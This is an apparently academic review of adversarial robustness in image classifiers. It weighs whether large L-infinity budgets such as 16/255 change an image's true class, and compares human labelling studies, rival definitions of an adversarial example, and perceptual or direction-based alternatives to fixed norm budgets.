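Accuracy at 16/255 rose sharply during 2018. In March, Kannan and colleagues reported 3.9 per cent for adversarial training under targeted attacks of up to ten steps. In December, Xie and colleagues reported 52.5 per cent for adversarial training without denoising layers, also under a ten-step targeted attack. They used a larger network, trained it only on attacked pictures, and gave the training attack 30 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because Kannan and colleagues tried more kinds of attack and reported the worst result, but that can hardly explain a difference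 of almost 50 points. Many of the attacked pictures therefore still showed their original classes, even though the model in March classified only 3.9 per cent correctly.

The progress at 4/255 since 2019 also suggests that the older networks were far from the limit of achievable robustness. It doesn't establish how much of the gain would remain at 16/255, because a network can resist small changes well and still fail completely against larger ones.

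Even current robust networks draw the boundaries between classes differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks gave confident but different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each network matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

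The figure of one half follows largely from the design of the test. When two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, exactly one network matches, so the average over all the networks has to be close to 50 per cent. The result shows only that no network was clearly better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind, and they were not perturbed photographs. But the gap makes it unsafe to assume that a picture has changed class whenever a robust network's prediction changes.

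#### Training that breaks down

When Qin and colleagues trained networks with local linearization, clean accuracy fell from 72.7 per cent at 4/255 to 51.2 per cent at 16/255. A network that misclassifies about half of the unaltered images can't have high robust accuracy under any attack.

The training may also have stopped too soon. Qin and colleagues say they raised the budget slowly from 0 to 16/255 over 90 passes through the training pictures, but also that training ended after 55. If both numbers are correct and the increase was even, the network never trained at more than about 10/255. One of the numbers may be a misprint. For the 4/255 network, the increase took 20 of the 100 passes, which left 80 at the full budget.

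The way all three networks in the 16/255 rows were trained could explain their poor scores. Two trained only against targeted attacks, and the third may not have trained at the full budget. Their results are good evidence that these networks fail at 16/255, but weak evidence that every network must. Later researchers have designed training methods specifically for large budgets, which suggests that they also saw training as part of the problem.

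Low clean accuracy doesn't show whether training failed or the perturbations changed the images' true classes. If some images within the perturbation budget really do belong to another class, adversarial training gives the network conflicting labels, and one way to fit them is to stop distinguishing the two classes. Accuracy on unaltered images would then fall even if the training procedure worked perfectly.

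#### Pictures whose class has changed

Changed labels could explain most of the drop in accuracy only if people rejected the original label very often. In the feature-denoising results, the 16/255 network classified 668 of 1,000 pictures correctly before the attack and 75 after it, so the attack turned 593 correct answers into errors. The 4/255 network still classified 389 correctly under its smaller attack. For the 16/255 network to match that score, judges would have to decide that the picture no longer showed its original class in 314 of the 593 errors, or 53 per cent.

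That share seems high, given that an L-infinity attack must spread its changes thinly over the picture. A smaller share is plausible, since people in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues began to report an attacker's target class at L2 norms that a 16/255 perturbation can reach. The success of attacks with random targets also suggests a smaller share. It is hard to believe that one photograph lies within 16 steps of true examples of 400 different classes, so most of those successes must be mistakes by the network. Untargeted attacks are different because the attacker picks the easiest class, which is often a close relative of the original, so a small change might really make the original label doubtful.

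### Data that could separate the explanations

The easiest test is to run current networks at larger budgets. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which an attack on each image succeeds, then plot accuracy against budget. They did this for eight ImageNet models, including logit pairing and feature denoising models, with both targeted and untargeted attacks. If Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L scored much better at 16/255 than the networks of 2019, the weakness of those older networks would explain at least part of their poor results.

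A low score for these networks would be harder to interpret, because they trained at 4/255. Someone would then need to train the same design at 4, 8 and 16/255 against untargeted attacks, run each long enough at its full budget, and report accuracy on attacked training and test images. A network that resists attacks on the training images but not on new ones has failed to generalise. If it can't resist them even on the training images, either the training is inadequate or the labels within the perturbation balls conflict. A larger network or longer training would help only if the training is inadequate.

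Human judges need to check the labels. They should see the attacked images without a time limit and be free to choose the original class, the network's new class, both or neither. They should also label the unaltered images, because some ImageNet labels are already doubtful. Finally, they should label images with unrelated noise of the same size, which would show how many answers change only because the image is harder to see.

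In such a study, judges would need to check a sample of the network's supposed successes as well as its errors. A network that ignored the difference between a husky and a malamute would make invariance errors, which could raise its score at 16/255.

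## Definitions and proofs: when a fixed budget conflicts with the true label

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label, even if the attack has changed what the picture shows. Whether this is a flaw depends on the definition of an adversarial example, and researchers use several.

### Rival definitions of an adversarial example

In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to make a model give an incorrect output. This definition doesn't limit the size of the change or require it to be invisible. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term, acknowledged in a lecture that the field had no standard definition and that usage had changed, but he preferred the broad one.

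The broad definition is hard to test because someone has to supply the true label of every picture an attacker might make. Most experimenters avoid this by starting from a labelled picture and assuming that small changes don't change its true label. Goodfellow and Papernot describe this assumption later in their post.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions experimenters use by what each compares the model's answer with. Let *x* be the original image, *x*′ the altered image, *f* the model's answer and *O* the true label.

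| Definition | An attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq O(x)$ |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq O(x')$ |

The prediction-change definition counts any change in the model's answer inside the ball. The corrupted-instance definition, which robust accuracy uses, counts any answer that differs from the original label. The two differ only for pictures the model got wrong before they were altered, as may have happened with the bobsled labelled "tench". The error-region definition counts only answers that are wrong for the altered picture.

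A small example shows when the definitions agree. Suppose a picture is a single grey value, which people call "dark" below 128 and "light" from 128 up. The original has the value 120. With a budget of 4, an attacker can reach values from 116 to 124, which are all dark. With a budget of 16, the attacker can reach values from 104 to 136, and those from 128 up are light. The table compares three classifiers that all label the original correctly but switch to "light" at different values.

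| Classifier switches to "light" at | Budget 4, all definitions | Budget 16, prediction change or corrupted instance | Budget 16, error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 128 (always right) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 140 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

At a budget of 16, the classifier that is always right fails two of the definitions because it correctly changes its answer at 128. The classifier that switches at 140 passes both, although it calls nine light values dark. Diochnos and colleagues state that the definitions coincide whenever the model is right about the original and no change within the budget alters the true class.

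The definitions can also give very different numbers, as Diochnos and colleagues showed for simple yes-or-no rules. For example, each switch in a row might be on or off at random, and the true answer is "yes" if five particular switches are on. A program has learned a stricter rule that requires those five and 45 others. To change the program's answer, an attacker must flip 25 switches on average. To make the program wrong, the attacker can turn on whichever of the five switches are off, which takes two or three flips on average. The true answer is then "yes", but the program almost certainly still answers "no". If a test allowed ten flips and compared answers with the original label, the program would score about 97 per cent, even though an attacker could make it wrong almost every time with five flips or fewer.

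Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. They accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when nobody knows the true label of the altered picture, as is usual on ImageNet. They also note that Tsipras and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that is always right is also perfectly robust, whatever the budget.

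### The smallest change that alters the class

Tramèr and colleagues use the same distinction to argue that no single budget is right for a whole dataset. Their oracle gives every possible picture either a class or the answer "none of these", written ⊥. For a picture *x* with true class *y*, they define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

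A change that only makes the picture unrecognisable doesn't count. People have to see another class in it.

A distance agrees with the oracle if every picture of the same class as *x* is closer to *x* than any picture of a different class. Ordinary norms don't have this property. In the goldfinch photograph, for example, the pineapple and the faint random noise both have an L2 norm of 19. If a developer trains a model to resist every change up to a norm of 18, the model may still fail on the noise, which nobody can see. A budget of 20 covers the noise but also requires the model to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

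The general argument is the same. If the distance and the oracle disagree, some image of another class lies closer to the original than some image of the same class. A budget below ε\*(*x*) excludes the more distant same-class image, so the model may be too sensitive there. A budget above ε\*(*x*) includes the image of another class, so a model that meets the requirement makes an invariance error.

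Setting the budget too high is a more serious mistake than setting it too low, because training or testing above ε\*(*x*) rewards a wrong answer. A model trained at a small budget may still handle larger changes correctly, and a test at a small budget doesn't check them. The value of ε\*(*x*) varies from picture to picture, and it will usually be smaller in L2 norm when the object is small. A single budget is safe for the whole dataset only if it is below the smallest ε\*(*x*) of any picture.

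The paper's two ImageNet pictures illustrate this argument but don't measure ε\*. The goldfinch becomes a pineapple after a change of L2 norm 19, and a hermit crab becomes a strawberry after a change of norm 22. Tramèr and colleagues didn't search for the smallest change that would work, so these norms are only upper limits for those two photographs. They report no human labels for the changed pictures, although few people would dispute that the first shows a pineapple. The pictures are a sound objection to L2 budgets of about 20 on ImageNet, but they don't establish whether ε\* in the L-infinity norm is above or below 16/255 for most photographs.

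### Why no distance can fix this completely

A distance measure better than a norm would reduce the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that removing it entirely is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

A distance that agrees with the oracle for every picture can be turned into a perfect classifier. Given one labelled example of each class, the classifier assigns a new picture the class of the closest example. This is always right, because the example from the picture's own class must be closer than all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be turned into a distance that agrees with the oracle, by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

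The lemma rules out a perfect distance, but robustness testing doesn't need one. It needs only a set of changes that preserve the label, not every such change. A very small L-infinity ball meets this requirement for nearly any clear photograph. A score such as LPIPS could also improve on a norm without agreeing with people in every case.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit that applies to every classifier, including a human labeller. The limit covers any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For 224 by 224 colour images with 256 levels per channel, the paper's formula implies that about 98 per cent of the images in such a class are within an L2 distance of about 6 of an image outside it. That distance is roughly the largest L2 norm a 4/255 perturbation can have.

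The 98 per cent refers to all possible pictures that would receive the label, and most of those presumably contain far more noise than any photograph. The result therefore doesn't rule out robustness on ImageNet. The picture outside the class may also be one that people wouldn't label at all. For the L-infinity norm, the bound grows to the full brightness range, so it doesn't restrict a budget of 16/255.

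When a line drawing of a parachute is laid over a photograph, or even over random static, the thin lines are a small change by some measures, yet people see a parachute at once. Dai and Gifford argue from this example that a vision system that matches human vision shouldn't resist all small changes, because people respond to some of them.

### Digits that changed class within a certified budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested for invariance errors on MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations. For each test digit, their automated attack searches the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changes the test digit to look as much like the match as the L-infinity budget permits, without querying a model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand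 in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the altered digit gave it the same new label. Budgets here are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Budget | Automated changes that gave a new label | Hand-made changes that gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
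| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two. The new labels therefore came from the changes to the digits, not from careless judging.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran a model with a certificate at 0.4, a mathematical proof that, for 87 per cent of the test digits, no change within the budget can stop the model from giving the original label. On the 100 automated pictures, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the human labels only 63 per cent of the time (60 in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made pictures, it matched the human labels 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

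These figures depend almost entirely on how often people gave the perturbed picture a new label. A model that ignored the perturbations would match people on 12 per cent of the hand-made pictures and about 63 per cent of the automated ones, since the other 37 per cent have a new label. The certified model behaves almost exactly like that, as its certificate requires. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is no longer the true one for many of these pictures.

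Ordinary models also misclassified many of these pictures, though fewer than robust models did. On the automatically generated pictures at 0.4 that people relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 51 per cent of the time, while a network trained against attacks at 0.3 did so 16 per cent of the time. Another defence, whose developers had reported 60 per cent robust accuracy at 0.4, did so 8 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at different budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a small training budget doesn't completely prevent excessive invariance.

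According to Tramèr and colleagues, a model can ignore meaningful changes and still classify ordinary digits so well because a tidy dataset contains clues that are more stable than the meaning of the picture. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an eight, even though it doesn't define one, and changes of up to 0.4 don't easily disturb that number.

A toy problem with two features illustrates the conflict. The first feature equals +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true class. The second equals +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but it matches the class about 99 per cent of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores about 99 per cent, even against an attacker with a budget of 0.99, which is too small to change that feature's sign. But the attacker can easily change the sign of the first feature,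 which takes just over 0.5. This changes the true class but not the classifier's answer, so the test counts a wrong answer as correct.

Findings about digits may not apply to photographs. A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, more than six times the disputed ImageNet budget of 16/255. With the larger budget, someone can fade a white stroke to 60 per cent brightness and draw a new one at 40 per cent, making the digit hard to tell from a similar one. At 16/255, an attacker can change each colour value by only about 6 per cent of the range. But photographs have many more values, and they contain faint edges and textures that matter for recognition.

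Tramèr and colleagues mention a 2018 result on photographs at a budget closer to the disputed one. Sharif and colleagues found that L-infinity changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, though its images are tiny. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the trade-off was not yet apparent on ImageNet because nobody could train models with much robustness. But the best ImageNet networks now keep about 60 per cent accuracy at 4/255, so researchers could repeat the human test on them. The nearest human data for ImageNet photographs come from Gaziv and colleagues, who used L2 attacks and found that the classes people reported did change.

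### Large changes that leave the answer alone

An attacker can also look for changes so large that people no longer recognise the picture, while the model's prediction stays the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies this reversed attack, in which the budget sets a minimum distance from the original picture instead of a maximum. At each step, the attacker alters the picture to increase the model's confidence in the original class, then moves the result further away if it is closer than that minimum.

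On CIFAR-10, the model kept the original label for every picture, with nearly full confidence, at L2 distances of up to about 16. Five people labelled some of the same pictures and could answer "cannot tell". They were right 85 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures, 63 per cent at a minimum distance of 5, and 8 per cent at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time. The exact figures at 16 mean little because they come from only 12 judgements, but accuracy clearly fell as distance increased.

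Borji also tested a standard ImageNet network on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. He used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, in place of human judges. The ImageNet network's predictions stayed the same throughout, while CLIP's accuracy fell to 33 per cent for the largest changes. With random noise of the same size, CLIP's accuracy was 61 per cent. CLIP is only a rough substitute for a human judge, since it can also fail on pictures that people recognise.

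Most of these pictures don't count as invariance errors under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people see no other class in them. The correct answer for an unrecognisable picture is "none of these", which an ordinary ImageNet classifier can't give. Whether to count this as a failure of the model therefore depends on whether it should be able to decline to answer. The perturbations are also very large. At one of the middle settings on ImageNet, their L2 norm was about 61, two and a half times the largest norm possible at 16/255.

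The study is more informative about what adversarial training leaves out. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45 per cent accuracy under ordinary attacks, but the reversed attack succeeded every time. This isn't surprising, because adversarial training penalises a model for changing its prediction and never for keeping it. A stable prediction is poor evidence that a model still recognises the object.

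### Do the classes lie too far apart for a conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that in real datasets, images from different classes are much further apart than the usual budgets. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, next to their attack budget.

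| Dataset | Attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures exclude a few bad training examples from two of the datasets. From Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out two very noisy images and three pairs of identical images with contradictory labels.

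Yang and colleagues then prove that such data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose pictures of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and an attacker moves a picture by less than *r*. The altered picture is less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other class, so a classifier that chooses the closest class will keep the original label. Since accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data, they blame current training methods for the trade-off that researchers observe.

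The proof would cover even the disputed budget of 16/255 on the paper's version of ImageNet, because half of 0.180 is 0.09, or about 23/255. However, that version has only nine broad classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The full dataset's 1,000 classes include many similar ones, which could reduce the smallest distance between classes, while its larger images have more pixel values that can differ, which could increase it.

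But a large distance between the pictures in a dataset doesn't show that every picture between them keeps the same label. Suppose the dataset in the grey-value example contains only the values 120 and 180. They are 60 steps apart, so a budget of 16 looks safe, but an attacker can still change the dark picture's value from 120 to anything between 128 and 136, which is truly light. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing pictures, but an attacker can make new ones.

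This happens in practice on MNIST. The smallest distance between its training classes is 0.737, so the proof covers a budget of 0.3. At that budget, people gave new labels to 21 per cent of the pictures made automatically and 26 per cent of those made by hand. The classifier in the proof would keep the old labels and pass a standard robustness test perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model can fit its training data while being too robust only if the training pictures of different classes lie far enough apart. The separation that Yang and colleagues found therefore makes excessive invariance possible.

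Their measurements weaken one explanation for poor training at large budgets, that adversarial training assigns two labels to the same picture. This can't happen if training pictures of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, because the perturbation balls around them don't overlap. Adversarial training may still assign the label "goldfinch" to a picture that looks like another bird, and so train the network to ignore differences it needs to classify other pictures.

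Separation isn't a reliable guide to achievable robustness either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes and reports robust accuracies from 91.3 to 98.6 per cent. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that a picture can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the known examples of its own class. A classifier that relies on the closest known example would misclassify such a picture even without an attack.

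### Attackers who don't need to hide

Some researchers study robustness to protect real systems, and for them a visible perturbation may be perfectly acceptable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, list five kinds of limit on what an attacker may submit:

- The input must be indistinguishable from a given original.
- It must preserve the content of a given original, but the change may be obvious.
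- It must look like a real input, whatever its source.
- It must carry some required content, such as an advertisement.
- It may be anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool and where the change had to be indistinguishable. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past a program that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer builds a picture from scratch and needs only to deliver the advertisement. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which is easier than calculating a subtle pattern for it.

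This is a good answer to the complaint that 16/255 is visible. If attackers don't need to hide, visibility alone is no reason to exclude a perturbation from a security test. But the argument doesn't answer the complaint about labels. The pirate must preserve the fight and the spammer the advertisement, so a change that destroys the content is a failed attack. Someone running such a test still needs to check that the content has survived.

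The same examples also suggest that 16/255 is not a realistic security limit, because none of these attackers would keep every colour value within 16 steps of an original. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change for people but usually a large one in any of the usual norms. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because it allows changes that are more obvious while still excluding many that people would hardly notice. A developer who takes the security argument seriously would have to define what an attacker could do to a particular system, and might not use a norm ball at all.

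### Whether a larger budget is simply a stricter test

A defender of 16/255 could say that the larger budget does no harm, because a model that gives the original label everywhere in the 16/255 ball must also do so everywhere in the 4/255 ball inside it. Gilmer and colleagues express the same principle in terms of attackers, noting that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. They treat a result that violates this principle as a sign of a faulty evaluation.

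The MNIST networks of Tramèr and colleagues follow this pattern when scored by the original labels.

| Training budget | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | Accuracy under attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Training at 0.4 did not reduce robustness at 0.3, whereas training at 0.3 gave almost no protection at 0.4. On these figures alone, a developer would always choose the larger budget. On ImageNet, however, the network that Qin and colleagues trained for 16/255 had clean accuracy more than 20 points lower than their network for 4/255.

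Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a model's score at 16/255 guarantees at least as high a score at 4/255 on the same pictures. But a low score at 16/255 doesn't show how the model would do at 4/255, and most ImageNet scores at 16/255 have been low. Both scores also measure agreement with the original label, so they don't distinguish a model that recognises the object despite the perturbation from one that keeps its prediction after the class has really changed.

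If some pictures within 16/255 do belong to another class, the larger budget changes what the test measures as well as making it stricter. The grey-value classifier that is always right passes at a budget of 4 but fails at 16. The one that switches too late, at 140, passes at both, so a ranking at 16 would place it above the classifier that makes no mistakes.

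## Proposals that change which perturbations count

Whether a change alters an image's class depends on what the change depicts as well as on its size, and the smallest change that does so differs from image to image. Several groups have therefore tried to replace the rule "at most ε for every colour value" with one that matches human judgement more closely.

### A learned perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* limits the attacker by LPIPS, the score that compares a network's internal responses to two pictures. If φ(*x*) is the list of all those responses, suitably normalised, the attacker may use any picture *x*′ with

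$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This version drops the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root, so its values can't be compared directly with the LPIPS scores given earlier.

The permitted set is no longer a box, so the attacker can't get back inside it by clipping each colour value. The paper's strongest attack uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

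Here *L* is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the true class. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance outside it. The attacker starts with a small λ. If the resulting image lies outside the limit, the attacker multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for at most five rounds. If the image is still outside after the last round, a separate routine moves it back.

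The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements online to check the distance against human vision. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then either the same photograph or an attacked version of it. They said whether the two pictures were the same. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and each attack targeted a network trained to resist it. The table shows how often people answered "different".

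| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (norm 2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual attack (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People also answered "different" for 4.1 per cent of the identical pairs. The L-infinity row is directly relevant to the dispute over visibility because it covers ImageNet photographs and attacks on robust networks. At 8/255, half the disputed budget, people noticed far more changes than false alarms can explain. Even changes at 4/255 were not strictly imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected twice as many attacks at 8/255, but they had seen examples beforehand and were not limited to one second per picture.

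The perceptual attack's changes were also perceptible at its medium limit of 0.5, although the paper describes them as imperceptible. But most people missed them when comparing two pictures in quick succession, so a small LPIPS limit probably preserves the label in most cases.

The main benefit of LPIPS is in training. The researchers trained one network on ImageNet-100 against LPIPS-limited attacks, and others against one conventional type of attack each. They tested every network with five attacks: L-infinity at 4/255, L2, a JPEG-based attack, small spatial distortions and recolouring. An image counted towards the "all five" score only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

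| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity, 4/255 | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS-limited attacks | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The network trained with LPIPS had seen none of the five attacks in training, but it resisted all of them on about a third of the pictures. The trade-off was lower accuracy on unaltered pictures and under L-infinity attacks. The 0.5 per cent in the second row shows that the usual benchmark can mislead, since a network can keep more than half its accuracy at 4/255 but almost none of it when the attacker can use other kinds of perturbation.

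The last column shows that robustness under this approach is far from solved. The scores also depend heavily on software details such as the routine that returns pictures to the permitted set, whereas clipping to an L-infinity box has no comparable ambiguity. Against the same LPIPS-trained network, the paper's other perceptual attack left 45.2 per cent accuracy with one such routine and 28.7 per cent with another.

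LPIPS also relies on a network that can be fooled, as *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* demonstrated. An attacker under an LPIPS limit therefore has an incentive to look for changes that people see clearly but that barely affect the LPIPS distance. LPIPS may even fail to separate perturbations that change an image's apparent class from those that don't. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found this failure on small CIFAR-10 pictures when LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, the network used for the tests above. An adversarially trained network separated the two kinds much better, presumably because it responds more to the features that people use.

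### A limit that depends on direction

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call a direction unsafe if moving an image along it eventually turns it into an image of something else. For example, moving a photograph of a bobsled towards a photograph of a washer eventually turns it into a washer. They measure how far a perturbation goes in any unsafe direction and ignore the rest of the perturbation.

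In practice, they choose 50 varied training pictures from each class, which gives nearly 50,000 reference pictures of other classes for any photograph. For a reference picture *x̃*, the unsafe direction *u* is the difference *x̃* − *x* divided by its length. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}$$

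The product ⟨δ, *u*⟩ is the distance that δ travels in the direction *u*. Dividing it by half the distance to the reference picture gives a score of 1 when δ goes halfway there. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb, since nobody knows where along the line the class changes.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, both with a grey value of 100. One reference picture from another class has the values 180 and 160. It is at a Euclidean distance of 100 in the direction (0.8, 0.6), so half the distance is 50. Another reference picture has the values 100 and 60. It is at a distance of 40 in the direction (0, −1), so half the distance is 20. All three perturbations below have an L-infinity norm of 16.

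| Perturbation | Score towards (180, 160) | Score towards (100, 60) | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+16, +16) | 22.4 / 50 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| (+16, −16) | 3.2 / 50 = 0.06 | 16 / 20 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (−16, +16) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 0.5 would allow the perturbations in the first and last rows and exclude the one in the middle. The perturbation in the last row leads away from both reference pictures, so its score stays at zero however large it becomes. This is a weakness, because the limit would allow a change that destroys the picture, as long as the result didn't resemble a reference picture. Muthukumar and colleagues accept this weakness, and say they did not design the measure to recognise pictures unlike any real photograph.

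They tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. For comparison, they used the difference between two validation photographs of different classes as a change that certainly alters the label. For one photograph of a lionfish, strong Gaussian noise had an L-infinity norm of 0.88 and a projected displacement of 0.51, while replacing the photograph with one of another class had a norm of 0.90 and a projected displacement of 3.30. Strong speckle noise had a norm of 0.91 but a projected displacement of only 0.46, so any L-infinity limit that excludes the replacement would also exclude this noise. A projected displacement limit of 1 allows both kinds of noise and excludes the replacement.

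The measure handled other changes less well. For the same lionfish, fog scored 1.87, snow 2.53 and a plain increase in brightness 1.41. Brightening doesn't change what the picture shows, but it moves the picture towards every bright photograph in the reference set. Replacing one photograph with another is also easy to detect, so detecting it is little evidence that the measure would catch a faint washer beside a bobsled. A washer drawn by an attack need not line up, pixel by pixel, with any washer among the 50 reference pictures, so the attack could move the image only slightly towards each of them.

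At 16/255, the natural limit of 1 hardly restricts an attacker. A perturbation within that budget has an L2 norm of at most 24.3, so it can get halfway to a reference picture only if that picture is less than 48.6 away. The two pictures would then differ by a root-mean-square average of less than 32 steps per colour value, and unrelated photographs usually differ by much more. Muthukumar and colleagues used a far stricter limit when they tested robust networks. As they define the test, 16/255, or about 0.063, limits both the L-infinity norm and the projected displacement, so a perturbation may go only about 3 per cent of the way towards any reference picture.

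| Network | Accuracy with the L-infinity limit only | Accuracy with both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Muthukumar and colleagues read the higher scores as a sign that their rule removes unsafe perturbations, but the scores might also rise because the attack is weaker. They ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit and then corrected each perturbation to satisfy the new one. Their quick correction method shrinks the whole perturbation, so one at twice the permitted displacement would be halved, leaving changes of at most 8/255. They acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular rule often produce lower scores. A useful control would randomly reassign the amounts of shrinking among the same perturbations and compare the accuracy.

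The middle column is useful regardless of the merits of projected displacement, because it shows how newer RobustBench networks perform at 16/255. ConvNeXt-L kept 25 per cent accuracy, more than three times the best untargeted result that Qin and colleagues measured in 2019. The failure at 16/255 in 2019 was therefore partly due to weak networks. But XCiT-L12's accuracy fell from 47.6 per cent at 4/255 to 4 per cent at 16/255, so robustness at the smaller size doesn't guarantee robustness at the larger one.

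### Budgets that vary by picture or region

A simpler change keeps the L-infinity norm but lets ε depend on the picture, or on the position within it:

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_i(x) \quad\text{for every colour value } i$$

Ideally, the budget for each picture would stay just below the smallest change that alters its true class. Nobody can compute that value for a photograph, so developers have used the model's predictions to limit the perturbation instead. In friendly adversarial training, the attack on a training picture stops soon after the model begins to misclassify it, so pictures that are easy to attack get smaller perturbations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* leaves a training picture unaltered if the model already misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 74.5 to 82.4 per cent and lowered accuracy under the combined attacks from 26.8 to 21.9 per cent.

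Such budgets reflect how easily perturbations change the model's prediction, which may be unrelated to what people see. Faint speckle may cause a model to misclassify a clear image of a bobsled, and the method would then train the model on less speckle.

Redgrave and Czajka vary the budget within each picture. Their method, salience-masked training, sets it to zero wherever a map marks the picture as important for the class, and leaves it at ε everywhere else. It does this by making an ordinary attack and then erasing the part that falls on the marked area. The map can be a person's outline of the object, or it can mark the smallest set of colour values that together account for half of a robust network's gradient. They aim to let the model learn fine details of the object that adversarial training would otherwise teach it to ignore.

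Pixel-reweighted training, which Redgrave and Czajka use for comparison, does the opposite. It keeps the full perturbation budget in the regions that most affect the model's prediction and reduces it elsewhere, so that the model learns to resist perturbations to the object itself.

The study has no ImageNet results for either method. The closest test used ImageNet-sized images of 200 bird species and started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. All the methods trained at 8/255, and during testing the attacker could change any part of the image.

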